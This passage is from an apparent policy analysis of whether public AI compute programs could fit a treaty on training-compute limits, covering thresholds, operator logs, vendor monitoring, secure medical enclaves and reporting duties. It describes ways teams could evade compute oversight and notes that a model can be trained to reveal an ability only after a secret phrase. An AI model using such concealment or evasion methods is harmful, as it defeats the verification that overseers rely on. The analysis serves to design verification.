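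Startups requested even more compute from Sovereign AI, asking for 67 million GPU-hours in three months, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. A public program able to meet all these requests would have enough compute for a training run at California's threshold.

A project's award can also be larger than the compute it uses to train any one model. If a team divided the UK's maximum of 1.4 million GPU-hours evenly among 200 models, it would use about 10^22 FLOP on each, which is the reporting threshold. Scientists often need many training runs to compare methods or to measure how much a result varies by chance.

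The draft agreement leaves some doubt about how to count small training runs. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers train many versions of a model to find the best settings, so inspectors might treat 200 small runs as one large one. The definition does not specify how many runs count as "large-scale" or how similar the versions must be. A program would need a rule on this before it could tell applicants whether to report, because the choice could change an application's compute total by a factor of 200.

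### Starting from a model that already exists

Many projects on public machines start from a model that someone else has published. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose parameters anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A startup that spent an entire Playground award on improving it would add 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.14 percent. That addition would be too small to require a report, but the resulting model's total training compute would be five times what the draft allows for a new model.

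The draft's lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training corresponds to about 70,000 H100-hours. A Fast Lane company would stay below it. A British team with 150,000 GPU-hours could exceed it, though with approval the team could lawfully use the same award to train a new model. The draft counts any further training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, whatever the model's size. A hospital group would therefore face the lower ceiling if it kept improving a small image model from 2024, but the higher one if it trained a new model from scratch.

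Existing laws deal with further training in different ways. SB 53 adds the computation for later modifications to that for the original model, so a company that heavily modified a model just below 10^26 FLOP could cross the threshold with a small run. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team takes on a provider's duties for a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For gpt-oss-120B, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.2 million H100-hours, and a team would need one of the very largest public awards to exceed it.

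Developers can also benefit from an existing model without modifying it, through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new project's GPU-hours don't include the computation used to train the stronger model, which may be a thousand times greater. A program could ask applicants where their training data came from as well as which model they started with, but applicants could lie about either.

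### Falling computation for the same ability

Better training methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests. A size limit set today would therefore allow more capable models each year, even if nobody broke it.

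Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this is happening. They work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind. They first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score, C, for each model. They then related the score to the model's training computation, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more computation, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained all the models in a family by the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep the score the same, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, so the computation needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

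The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only twelve Llama models. The factor is 4 for the Llama 2 family and 20 for the Llama 3.1 family. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50 and could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

Most other estimates are somewhat lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its estimate on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it attributes a factor of about 3.2 a year to better algorithms, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. The highest figure comes from a LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, about how quickly later developers can match an earlier model. One commenter on the post considers 60 an overestimate.

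Training a model with 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, another team could match the model with 117,000 GPU-hours after one year and 19,500 after two, which would fit within a Rapid Access award. After three years, the team would need 3,300 GPU-hours, which a Playground award would more than cover. If the requirement fell threefold each year instead, the team would need 26,000 GPU-hours after three years, which would still fit within a Fast Lane award.

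Small training runs may benefit less than large ones from newer methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested how much compute modern methods save compared with an LSTM, an older type of language model. At around 10^15 FLOP, the total saving was only about eightfold, whereas an earlier estimate had put a decade of progress at 22,000-fold. Much of the saving came from the move to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and from a better balance between model size and data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. These results suggest that a limit of 10^22 FLOP could weaken more slowly than one of 10^25, but the tests were millions of times smaller than the awards discussed here, so they do not show how fast it would weaken. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they lacked the data to test the alternative.

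Public programs support research that could speed up this trend. The *AI open access call*, for example, invited proposals for "novel algorithms and software tools". Some such projects would improve particular scientific models without helping anyone train general-purpose AI, but a more efficient training algorithm developed on Isambard-AI could make the treaty's size limits less effective on every other machine.

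### How close public machines are to the frontier

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to the company's chief science officer. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that some of these models advanced the frontier and some took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN.

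Given the disclosure, a national machine that cannot reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP may still be large enough to train a leading model. Isambard-AI could supply about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, probably enough for some of the Claude models. Its operator would have to give the whole machine to one project, and the project would need methods as good as Anthropic's, which the company keeps secret. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

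The final training run is also only part of what a leading developer pays for. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that spending. The rest had to cover other work, including experiments and answering customers' requests. A university with only enough GPU-hours for one full-size run would have none left for the experiments needed to make it succeed.

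backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing, because smaller unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's largest models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the latest methods might reduce this to 10^26, which would still require a very large cluster. On his figures, no current public award comes within a factor of ten of such a model, but a fully dedicated national supercomputer might come close.

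Anthropic supported a legal threshold of 10^26 when it backed SB 53, but in June 2026, before the disclosure, it began recommending 10^25. McCandlish said that the higher threshold could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. A threshold of 10^25 would still be above every award in the table except a year of Isambard-AI.

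Repeatedly lowering thresholds would be hard on public programs. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, EuroHPC JU would have to cut its maximum Fast Lane award from 50,000 GPU-hours to about 8,300 after one year and 1,400 after two to keep recipients from training more capable models than they can now. Unless the limits applied only to general-purpose AI, climate and fusion researchers would also lose computing time because of progress in language models. The programs are instead raising their limits, with UKRI increasing its maximum competitive award more than ninefold in 2026.

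Limits could instead be based on a measurement of the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More efficient methods would lower the loss and bring a model closer to the limit, even if its training used no more FLOP. However, the loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code. A team on a public machine could start from a published model below the limit and use its whole award for reinforcement learning. The measure would also not work for a model of proteins or sea ice, which does not predict ordinary text.

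## Conditions of use, private contributors and enforcement

An award limits how much a team can train, but the team decides what to run once it has a login. The machine's operator is usually best placed to see whether the work still matches the application. Operators keep detailed records of jobs, mainly for billing and maintenance, and they can lock users out. In the United States, however, companies supply part of the NAIRR's computing, so the body that approves a project often does not run the hardware.

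### What operators can see

ABCI has unusually precise definitions of what its operator may record. They appear in AIST's *Terms of Use for the Shared High-Performance Computer, ABCI* (2018), which AIST last amended in 2020. These terms apply to AIST's own research units, while outside customers sign a separate agreement. AIST distinguishes three kinds of operational data:

- **File information:** the size of each stored file and the dates when users created and changed it
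- **Use information:** the programs that users run, and the type and amount of computing they use
- **Performance information:** how heavily a program loads the processors, GPUs and memory

AIST may not look at a group's programs, data or results without the explicit consent of the group's responsible user. It can make exceptions for contractors who run the system and for legal demands from a court or government body. After a legal demand, it must notify the research unit, so a team under investigation would find out about the demand.

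These records could still expose a project that differs from its application. The hypothetical team that planned to train a chatbot told reviewers that it would make 200 short runs of a protein model. A single job that occupied hundreds of GPUs for days would clearly not match that plan. The team could disguise the training by saving and restarting it 200 times, so that each job used about 370 GPU-hours, as in the application. But each saved copy of the chatbot would be about twice the size of a saved copy of the protein model. An operator who compared file sizes with the application might notice, unless the team had split the copies into smaller files.

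The logs are better evidence of how much computing a team used than of what it trained. The team's 74,000 GPU-hours on ABCI 3.0 could have provided at most 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, assuming the chips ran at peak speed throughout. An inspector would struggle to get a more exact figure from the performance data, because GPU load is usually measured as the share of time a chip is busy, and a busy chip may be running far below its peak speed.

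Operators also differ in what they may use the logs for. AIST can use them to charge for computing, help users and manage the system. Its terms do not mention checking whether a project has kept to its purpose, though "managing" might cover that. Sweden's national supercomputing organization, NAISS (2026), explicitly reserves the right to monitor and log all usage to verify that users follow its terms. In the United States, ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) allows monitoring but permits sharing logged information only with organizations that cooperate with ACCESS, and only for purposes such as accounting and security. A treaty inspector would probably not qualify unless ACCESS changed the policy.

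### Stopping a project

Quotas are the simplest control. When an ABCI group runs out of points, its members can no longer use the machine. But a research unit can ask for more points at any time and pay for them later, so the quota does little to limit total computation. By contrast, Isambard-AI's operator, BriCS, is not permitted to add node-hours to an award or extend a project, according to its *Applying for Access*. Users must ask the body that made the award. This separation would be useful in a treaty, because an operator could not openly give a favoured team more time. The University of Bristol does have a share for its own academics, but those awards are much smaller than UKRI's Gateway awards.

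AIST and ACCESS both limit users to the purpose in their application, but neither says how much a project can change before it needs new approval. A team approved to work on lung scans could probably switch to liver scans without new approval, but not to chatbots.

AIST can suspend or cancel a group's access if the group breaks the rules, or for "management" reasons that it does not have to disclose. It can also cancel single jobs that might disrupt the service, normally after warning the responsible user. It could not cancel a prohibited training run on those grounds if the run caused no technical trouble, so it would have to suspend the group instead. AIST deletes a group's files six months after the service ends, which would give investigators some time to secure evidence.

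Under ACCESS's policy, the organization that granted access, the project leader and the center that runs the machine can suspend or terminate a user's access. Neither this policy nor AIST's terms require the operator to publish its suspensions. A foreign government therefore cannot tell from the rules how often operators use these powers, or whether they would use them against a team with political support.

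### What companies have given the NAIRR

According to Dahan and colleagues, the NAIRR's federally supported machines included 1,360 H100-generation GPUs in January 2026, as well as many older chips. The machines are spread over five university centers. Companies have contributed cloud credits, dedicated servers and access to finished models. The table compares the main pledges on NSF's list as of July 2026 with what applicants could request in January.

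| Company | Pledge during the pilot | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on DGX Cloud | DGX Cloud paused |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits, and access to models | Open |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours | Open |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | Paused |
| Google | Notebook licenses, shared data and help with competitions | Google Cloud paused |
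| Cerebras | Up to four exaflops of computing on its own AI chips | Open |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model credits and accounts | Open |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change | Open |

These gifts vary greatly in size. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised its million GPU-hours on H100s, according to NSF. That is about as much as all 1,360 of the federal H100-generation chips could supply in a month. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit a single training run that used all of those hours. Anthropic's gift is access to a model that the company runs itself. Researchers send the model requests and get no chips for training, which makes this kind of contribution much easier to supervise.

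Nvidia gave each research group at least four dedicated DGX servers for at least a month. If each server has eight H100s, that comes to about 23,000 GPU-hours, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the draft's Monitored Threshold. One University of Michigan team used a cluster of 40 GPUs from its NAIRR award to develop MIST, a family of models that predict the properties of molecules. The team also used 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a supercomputer at a national laboratory, so neither operator could have calculated the project's total computation from its own logs.

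Some companies also choose projects to work with directly. In August 2025 Microsoft offered to support up to three large projects with as much as $3.5 million in Azure credits each, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). An award in dollars is even harder to compare with a treaty threshold than one in GPU-hours, because the amount of computing it buys also depends on the price. An award of $3.5 million would buy enough for a prohibited run only if an H100-hour cost less than $5, so a discount from Microsoft could put a project over the threshold.

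### Who can enforce the conditions

The center that runs a federally funded supercomputer has the logs and can close accounts, but several organizations share these tasks on donated hardware. NSF oversees the program, and under its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the new Operations Center must set security requirements for users, partners and resources. The companies that donate hardware run it under their own terms, and universities employ most of the users.

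Universities may be held responsible for what their academic users do. A DGX Cloud license from Nvidia treated a breach by an academic user as a breach by the university. This gives the university a reason to act on complaints, but the university sees little of the work because its staff and students log in to someone else's computers.

Suppose a university laboratory wins $200,000 in cloud credits through ACCESS to train a model that finds tumours in medical scans. At $4 per H100-hour, the credits buy 50,000 GPU-hours. If a doctoral student used the last 25,000 to train a general chatbot instead, the training run would take about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require advance approval under the draft agreement.

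The laboratory would receive its credits through ACCESS's *CloudBank*, a portal that also handles NAIRR awards. CloudBank creates the laboratory's accounts with Amazon, Google, IBM or Microsoft, monitors usage, deducts charges from the award and sends spending alerts. If the student rented the same machines at the same pace, the bill would look much the same as before. The student could also spread the work over several clouds, since an award can be used on all four and a laboratory can add accounts later.

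The cloud company would know which machines the laboratory had rented and when. It might also notice a large download of text. But training a chatbot is an ordinary use of a commercial cloud, so it would not normally alert the company's security staff. They could recognize a problem only if they had the approved application and a reason to compare it with the logs. In the NAIRR, company representatives may have seen the application when the matching committee assigned resources, but the people who watch the accounts may not have it.

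ACCESS has the application and could see the spending through CloudBank, but it would have to ask the laboratory or the cloud company what the student was training. The project leader is the most likely to notice, because half the credits would be gone without any new results on tumours. If the leader was involved in the plan, the other parties would have no obvious reason to investigate.

Once someone noticed, the project leader, ACCESS or the cloud company could stop the run within minutes by shutting the student out. Recovering the model would be harder, because the student might already have downloaded a saved copy. In that case, closing the account would only prevent further training on that cloud. The university could discipline the student and search the laboratory's computers, which neither ACCESS nor the cloud company could do.

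### Should vendors do the observing?

Cloud companies have some advantages over public operators in monitoring how compute is used. They already measure use closely because they charge for it, and they have staff who look for abuse at all hours. Some also have very broad rights. In proof-of-concept projects, which are limited-time trials of DGX Cloud, Nvidia monitors customers' jobs, uploaded data and logs, and can end their access at any time without liability (Nvidia, 2025). AIST, by comparison, needs consent or a legal demand to look at its users' data. Nvidia's proof-of-concept terms do not mention the NAIRR, so Nvidia may have weaker rights over users with research awards.

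Those terms also show why a treaty body might hesitate to rely on a vendor. Nvidia uses the monitoring to improve its products as well as for support and security, and customers must be available for user-experience research. Microsoft gave the projects in its $3.5 million partnership access to Microsoft Discovery, a research product that it sells to companies. For its larger clusters, Microsoft also favors projects that can start immediately and use the GPUs fully. These conditions are reasonable for a donor, but they give the company an interest in attracting and keeping heavy users. A company that reported its users to foreign inspectors could lose customers.

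The conflict is greater for contributors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the kind of frontier models that a compute agreement would restrict. Researchers might not want a possible competitor to examine their code. A rival state would also have reason to doubt records from a company subject to the agreement.

The NAIRR Pilot tells applicants that each provider has its own privacy and security arrangements. An inspector who followed one project from Azure to a federal supercomputer might therefore find different kinds of logs, with different retention periods and access rules.

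Private contributions can also be paused or end. Contributions from DGX Cloud, Amazon and Google Cloud were already paused in September 2025, according to the NAIRR Pilot (2025), and were still paused four months later. Projects in Microsoft's large partnership had to use their credits by June 15, 2026. Projects in a partnership run by IBM, Red Hat and the Mass Open Cloud had to finish by July 1, according to Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects* (2025). An agreement that relied on a contributor's logs would need the contributor to keep them after its contribution ended.

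Companies can also find other programs to support. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to a separate American research effort. The total is nearly fifty times what Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged to the NAIRR. Public money is not entirely dependable either. GovExec reports that NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection.

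### Using the logs to check purpose

The programs come closer to fulfilling the treaty's fourth function, observing the use, than its second, knowing the purpose. They measure computing time well and can stop a project quickly. Their main weakness is that nobody routinely compares the logs with the approved plan. For the NAIRR's donated hardware, different organizations often hold the plan and the logs.

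A program could fix much of this by keeping a short record of every large job, with the number of chips, the hours, the project and the sizes of any saved models. Each month, someone with access to the project's application would compare it with the records and ask about any differences. The operator's terms would have to allow this use of the logs, as NAISS's already do. For the largest runs, the operator would also need permission to inspect the code and a sample of the data, which AIST's terms currently forbid without the responsible user's consent. Researchers with confidential data would object, and some would take their work elsewhere.

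The public staff who support donated hardware could carry out some of these checks. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes how NSF paid the center to help NAIRR teams set up their dedicated DGX Cloud systems and to monitor performance. The center's staff could compare a team's jobs with the team's application, so the decision would not be left to Nvidia. But they would still be Americans paid by the American government, so a rival state would want its own means of verification.

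The NAIRR Operations Center could write a common logging rule into its security requirements. Federally funded centers would have little choice but to follow it, but a company that donates computing could stop donating rather than comply. An agreement might therefore have to exclude donated computing from the permitted-use tier unless the donor accepted the same inspections as a public center.

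## Secure enclaves for sensitive research

Researchers who work on medical records often have a legal duty to hide their data from outsiders, which would include inspectors as well as other users. A few computing centers offer them a secure enclave, a closed environment in which approved people can use sensitive data but cannot freely copy it out. Centers vet enclave users more strictly than users of ordinary research machines, but enclaves also make it harder for anyone else to see what the machine is doing.

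### Why patient records need a separate environment

Hundreds of projects may share an ordinary supercomputer. Their members log in through the same servers, keep files on the same storage system and can usually download software from the internet. One wrong setting can expose a file to people outside the project, and data can remain in a server's memory after a job ends. Those risks might be acceptable for astronomy data, but the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires American hospitals and their partners to protect identifiable health information. The National Center for Computational Sciences at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built its enclave, CITADEL, for such data.

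Removing patients' names does not always hide their identities. A genome can identify a person, and a doctor's notes may mention a rare disease, a date and a small town, which together could identify the patient. Some projects also need the original text. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston et al., 2025) describes a cancer project at Oak Ridge that trains language models on raw pathology reports, which contain protected health information. The team used one of its models to process 2.7 million reports from six cancer registries.

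### NAIRR Secure

When the NAIRR Pilot began in January 2024, one of its four parts was NAIRR Secure, for AI research that needs privacy and security protections. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were to lead it. According to *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024), the Department of Energy kept Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer running until October 2024, almost a year longer than planned, partly for such research. Researchers on Summit could use CITADEL, which Oak Ridge had developed with the Department of Veterans Affairs to analyze veterans' health records. NIH planned to contribute health records and a large collection of Covid patient data, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIH Explores AI Opportunities Through Strategic Plan, Partnerships and Programs*.

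It is hard to tell exactly which projects received access to NAIRR Secure. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists eight of the first NAIRR projects as using the department's machines, but does not identify any as NAIRR Secure projects. Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024) describes one first-round award, to a Vanderbilt team working with Oak Ridge. OpenMined's *One Year In* mentions an Oak Ridge team that used NAIRR Secure resources to generate artificial cancer reports.

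Oak Ridge and NIH also began a project on Frontier, Summit's successor, to make synthetic versions of Covid patients' records. Synthetic records do not describe real patients, but a good set of them has the same overall statistics as the original data. Researchers without permission to see the real records might be able to use the synthetic ones.

Summit has since been dismantled, and its work on protected data has moved to Frontier, which is run by the Oak Ridge facility OLCF. OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025) describes two projects with patient data that Frontier hosted in December 2025: the cancer project and the Million Veteran Program, which looks for links between genes and disease. The NAIRR catalogue that Dahan and colleagues presented a month later listed a different enclave, one for statistical analysis of federal data. NORC, a research organization at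 the University of Chicago, was building it under a $9 million award that ran until August 2026, according to America's DataHub's *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service*.

NAIRR Secure has no clear place in the permanent program. Neither Bruch nor NSF mentions it when describing the new Operations Center's tasks. In its call for an operator, NSF referred to secure environments only among the pilot's demonstration projects. The Operations Center will not run research machines itself, so access to an enclave will still depend on what other agencies and laboratories offer.

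### Through the Oak Ridge enclave

A hospital research team that wants to train a model on pathology reports at Oak Ridge first needs peer review, an export-control review and signed agreements, according to OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*. An export-control officer places the project in one of three categories. Health records go in the strictest, along with technical data on weapons. The project leader must then join a call with a security officer to discuss the risks.

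The data's owner may impose further conditions. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* explains that NIH's data agreements specify the approved research, the authorized users and what happens to the data when the project ends. Because the agreements specify who may use the data, a professor cannot simply add a new doctoral student to the team.

Oak Ridge also checks each person. According to Abraham and colleagues, the laboratory searches restricted-party lists for citizens, permanent residents and their institutions, while other foreign nationals need its approval. If the search finds a match, the export-control officer and the counterintelligence office investigate. A notary or designated official then verifies the user's identity and login token. ABCI mostly leaves identity checks to the customer, so Oak Ridge's procedure would give a treaty body much better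 evidence of who holds an account.

Users can connect only from internet addresses that Oak Ridge has approved. They also get a separate username and set of files for each protected project. An inspector who saw a username in a job log could therefore identify both the person and the approved project.

The team uploads its reports through dedicated transfer servers and stores them on Arx2, a storage system that ordinary Frontier projects cannot access. Arx2 sits in locked cabinets and encrypts the data, and a separate system manages the keys.

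Inside the enclave, the team has no internet access. If its software needs a download to install, staff may set up a folder that the team can write to from the ordinary side of Frontier but only read from inside the enclave. The reports stay in the enclave. When the team submits a job, Frontier reboots the assigned servers and starts them with software that connects only to Arx2. It reboots them again after the job to clear the memory.

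Users move results out through the same transfer servers. OLCF explains how to move data in both directions but does not describe any staff review of what users take out. The team has signed data-handling rules and could face serious consequences for breaking them, but those rules do not physically prevent anyone from taking a file out.

### How a British enclave checks outputs

Researchers in the UK usually call an enclave a trusted research environment, and output review is standard in these environments. OpenSAFELY, which a team led from the University of Oxford built in 2020 to study Covid, is an unusually strict example. It lets researchers analyze the records of tens of millions of NHS patients without seeing any individual's record.

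Researchers using OpenSAFELY write their code on made-up data and submit it to run on the real patient records. Trained staff check the resulting tables and graphs before release. They look especially for small counts, because a table showing one patient with a rare disease in one town could identify that patient. OpenSAFELY keeps a public log of the jobs and requires researchers to publish their code.

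OpenSAFELY keeps the data secret while making the work fairly open. A foreign government could read the code without seeing any medical records, but it would still have to trust that the operator ran the published code. The method also suits statistics better than AI. AI developers often need to look at the examples their model gets wrong, and reviewers can spot a risky number in a table but not among billions of model parameters.

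### What inspectors would need to see

Oak Ridge's enclave is large enough that a treaty would have to account for it. OLCF reports that any of Frontier's 9,856 servers, each with four GPUs, can run in secure mode. At 40 percent utilization, the whole machine would reach the draft agreement's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in less than half an hour and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 in about two days. A government that wanted to hide a prohibited training run could call it a medical project and cite patient privacy to keep inspectors out.

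Most real medical projects would be far smaller. If the hospital team trained a model with 100 million parameters on 2.7 million reports, averaging 1,000 tokens each, ten passes through the data would take about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/600 of the Monitored Threshold. Inspectors would not need to read any of the reports if they had reliable evidence of the job's size.

The enclave's isolation could help provide that evidence, because all training data has to come in through the transfer servers. At 5 kilobytes each, the 2.7 million reports would total about 14 gigabytes, whereas the hypothetical chatbot team needed about 10 terabytes of text. A log of how much data comes in would show this difference without revealing the contents. It would be less useful for genetics, since the raw data from a hundred human genomes can also fill 10 terabytes.

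The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have the Technical Body's staff review confidential data on site for runs above the Monitored Threshold, but they might need to see only a small random sample. If half of a supposed medical dataset were ordinary web text, the chance that 20 randomly chosen items would all be medical would be about one in a million. Staff could black out the names in those 20 records before the review.

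The inspectors would have to choose the sample from the data that the chips actually read, since a dishonest team could prepare a separate folder of genuine medical records for them. The training software could record a digital fingerprint of each batch of data as it runs. Inspectors could then pick fingerprints at random and ask to see the matching records. They would also need assurance that the team had not altered the fingerprinting software.

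Law may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Some inspectors would be Chinese, but in April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled-access data. Some projects in Oak Ridge's strictest category use weapons-related data that foreigners generally cannot see without a US government license. Patients who agreed to medical research probably did not expect foreign officials to read their files, even with the names removed. The United States would have to create exceptions for inspectors or keep these projects below the threshold.

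The draft agreement would also allow more automated checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first. They want the parties to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could distinguish training from running a finished model. This would reduce the number of inspections. In an enclave, such a mechanism might report only how many chips were in use, for how many hours, and the total computation.

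Even that would require changes at Oak Ridge. The reboot that protects patient data also erases evidence from the servers' memory, so the device would have to store its measurements elsewhere and send them out of a system designed to prevent outside connections. Security staff would reasonably worry that a foreign-approved device might leak patient data, while foreign inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the agreement's disadvantages.

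NIH may make it easier to agree on one inspection procedure for many enclaves. Its *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* argues for a single standard of protection for NIH controlled-access data, whether the data is in an NIH repository or on a university's computers. In December 2025, NIH proposed a new policy to strengthen and simplify its rules on such data (NIH 2025).

### Whether a trained model could leave

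A trained model can be the main result of a medical AI project, and keeping it in the enclave may defeat the project's purpose. Cancer registries already use a model from the Oak Ridge project to classify reports, which saves 46,000 hours of work a year, according to Abraham and colleagues. But a model can memorize parts of its training data. Someone with a copy might be able to extract a patient's details or work out whether a particular person's record was in the dataset.

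NIH restricts some models for this reason. According to a copy of an NIH notice on the grant-search site Granted AI, researchers who train generative AI on its controlled genomic data may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. These limits conflict with the NAIRR's policy, which, according to Dahan and colleagues, generally requires projects to make their research products openly available.

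The NIH rule would suit a compute agreement in one respect, since a model that stays with approved users cannot spread. However, deleting the model would destroy evidence. If inspectors later suspected a prohibited run, they would have no model to test unless the enclave kept a sealed copy, which NIH would have to permit.

If models could leave, an export check would need to cover both privacy and the treaty's limits. Privacy reviewers would try to make the model reproduce real records and test whether it behaves differently on patients from its training data. Treaty reviewers would check four other things:

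- **Origin:** whether the file matches the model saved at the end of the approved run, and which existing model the team started from.
- **Computation:** whether the total, including the original training of any starting model, is within the limits.
- **Size:** whether the file is as large as it should be. At 16 bits per parameter, a classifier with 100 million parameters takes 200 megabytes, while a chatbot with seven billion takes 14 gigabytes.
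- **Abilities:** whether the model can do things unrelated to its stated purpose, such as write computer code or answer general questions.

The last test is the least reliable. Developers can train a model to show an ability only after it receives a secret phrase, which a reviewer is unlikely to guess. Checks on the model's origin and computation would be harder to evade, as long as the team could not alter the logs.

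Even if exporting models were banned, a team could use a powerful model inside the enclave to write millions of pages of text, export them as synthetic patient records and train a second model on them elsewhere. Privacy reviewers might approve the export because the text contained no real patients' data. Treaty reviewers would have to read a random sample of any large synthetic dataset to check whether it consisted of medical records.

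Oak Ridge has some of the tools for such checks. Abraham and colleagues report that its security staff can scan storage systems for signs of intrusion and for unwanted data in AI datasets, and that they plan to assess the safety of language models that users bring in. The same staff could examine models before users take them out. A rival state would want its own inspectors to choose the tests and watch them run, but the inspectors could do this inside the enclave and leave with only the results.

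## Reporting and publication duties

Outside the enclaves, public compute programs generally expect users to make their work public. Award holders usually have to report to the program, acknowledge the machine in their papers and let the program publish some details of the project. These duties let a government show what its spending produced. A foreign government could also use the published details to learn about a project without the host state's help.

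### What each program requires

The NAIRR has the broadest openness rule. Both the NAIRR Pilot's first call and the later call text in Granted AI's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* state, "All project results must be open and publishable." Under the later call, teams are also expected to release all their project products, which would include models and datasets, "to the extent possible".

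NAIRR project leaders send updates of two or three paragraphs after one month and six months, and a three-page report at the end. The program posts each project's title and abstract, along with its leader's name and affiliation. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop were telling applicants that the program would also list the allocated resources. Resource providers send usage data to the program, which may share it with funding agencies and researchers, usually in aggregate but "potentially unfiltered".

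Startups are subject to the same rules, but a project leader who expects to produce commercially valuable intellectual property can ask the assigned provider, which may itself be an AI company, to accommodate that. The call does not specify how much the team could then keep secret.

In Europe, AI Factories users agree to credit the machine, contribute to dissemination events and, in EuroHPC JU's words, "produce and submit a report after completion of a resource allocation". Even the smallest mode, Playground, has a final report form. IZUM gives users three months after an allocation ends to report their results and comment on their use of the machine.

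Researchers with Regular or Extreme Scale awards must also publish their results in the scientific literature and present them at conferences, according to the University of Stuttgart's *EuroHPC*. Under EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, any European organization, including companies, may use the machines for research with openly available results. The general commitments for AI Factories users do not include publishing results. A startup could therefore use 2 million GPU-hours to train a model, file its report and never publish its training methods, unless the call it applied under required publication.

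The British rules are harder to interpret. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* require users of Isambard-AI to "disseminate the useful results acquired from all research", make all results freely available, and agree "to not use the System for any commercial use". However, UKRI's Rapid Access route gives businesses time on the same machine to develop AI products before launch. Sovereign AI's large awards to startups also provide time on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. DataCentreNews UK reports that Cosine, a British company with a state-backed computing award, develops its own models and sells software built on them.

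Under a literal reading of the Access Terms, a company must publish its results and cannot use the machine to build a product. But UKRI sends separate terms with each offer, so the award letter probably determines what a company can keep private. An outsider could not tell from the Access Terms alone whether a particular company had to publish.

The grant that paid for Isambard-AI has a clearer reporting rule. UKRI can require a final report within three months of the grant's end, and it will not consider new applications from the grant holder while the report is overdue. These terms, which the University of Bristol reproduces, bind the university but do not require each research team to file a report.

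ABCI requires customers who want its discounted rate to agree that a report on their results "can be submitted and made public each fiscal year". The report is due by April 30, a month after the fiscal year ends, and ABCI posts a public version.

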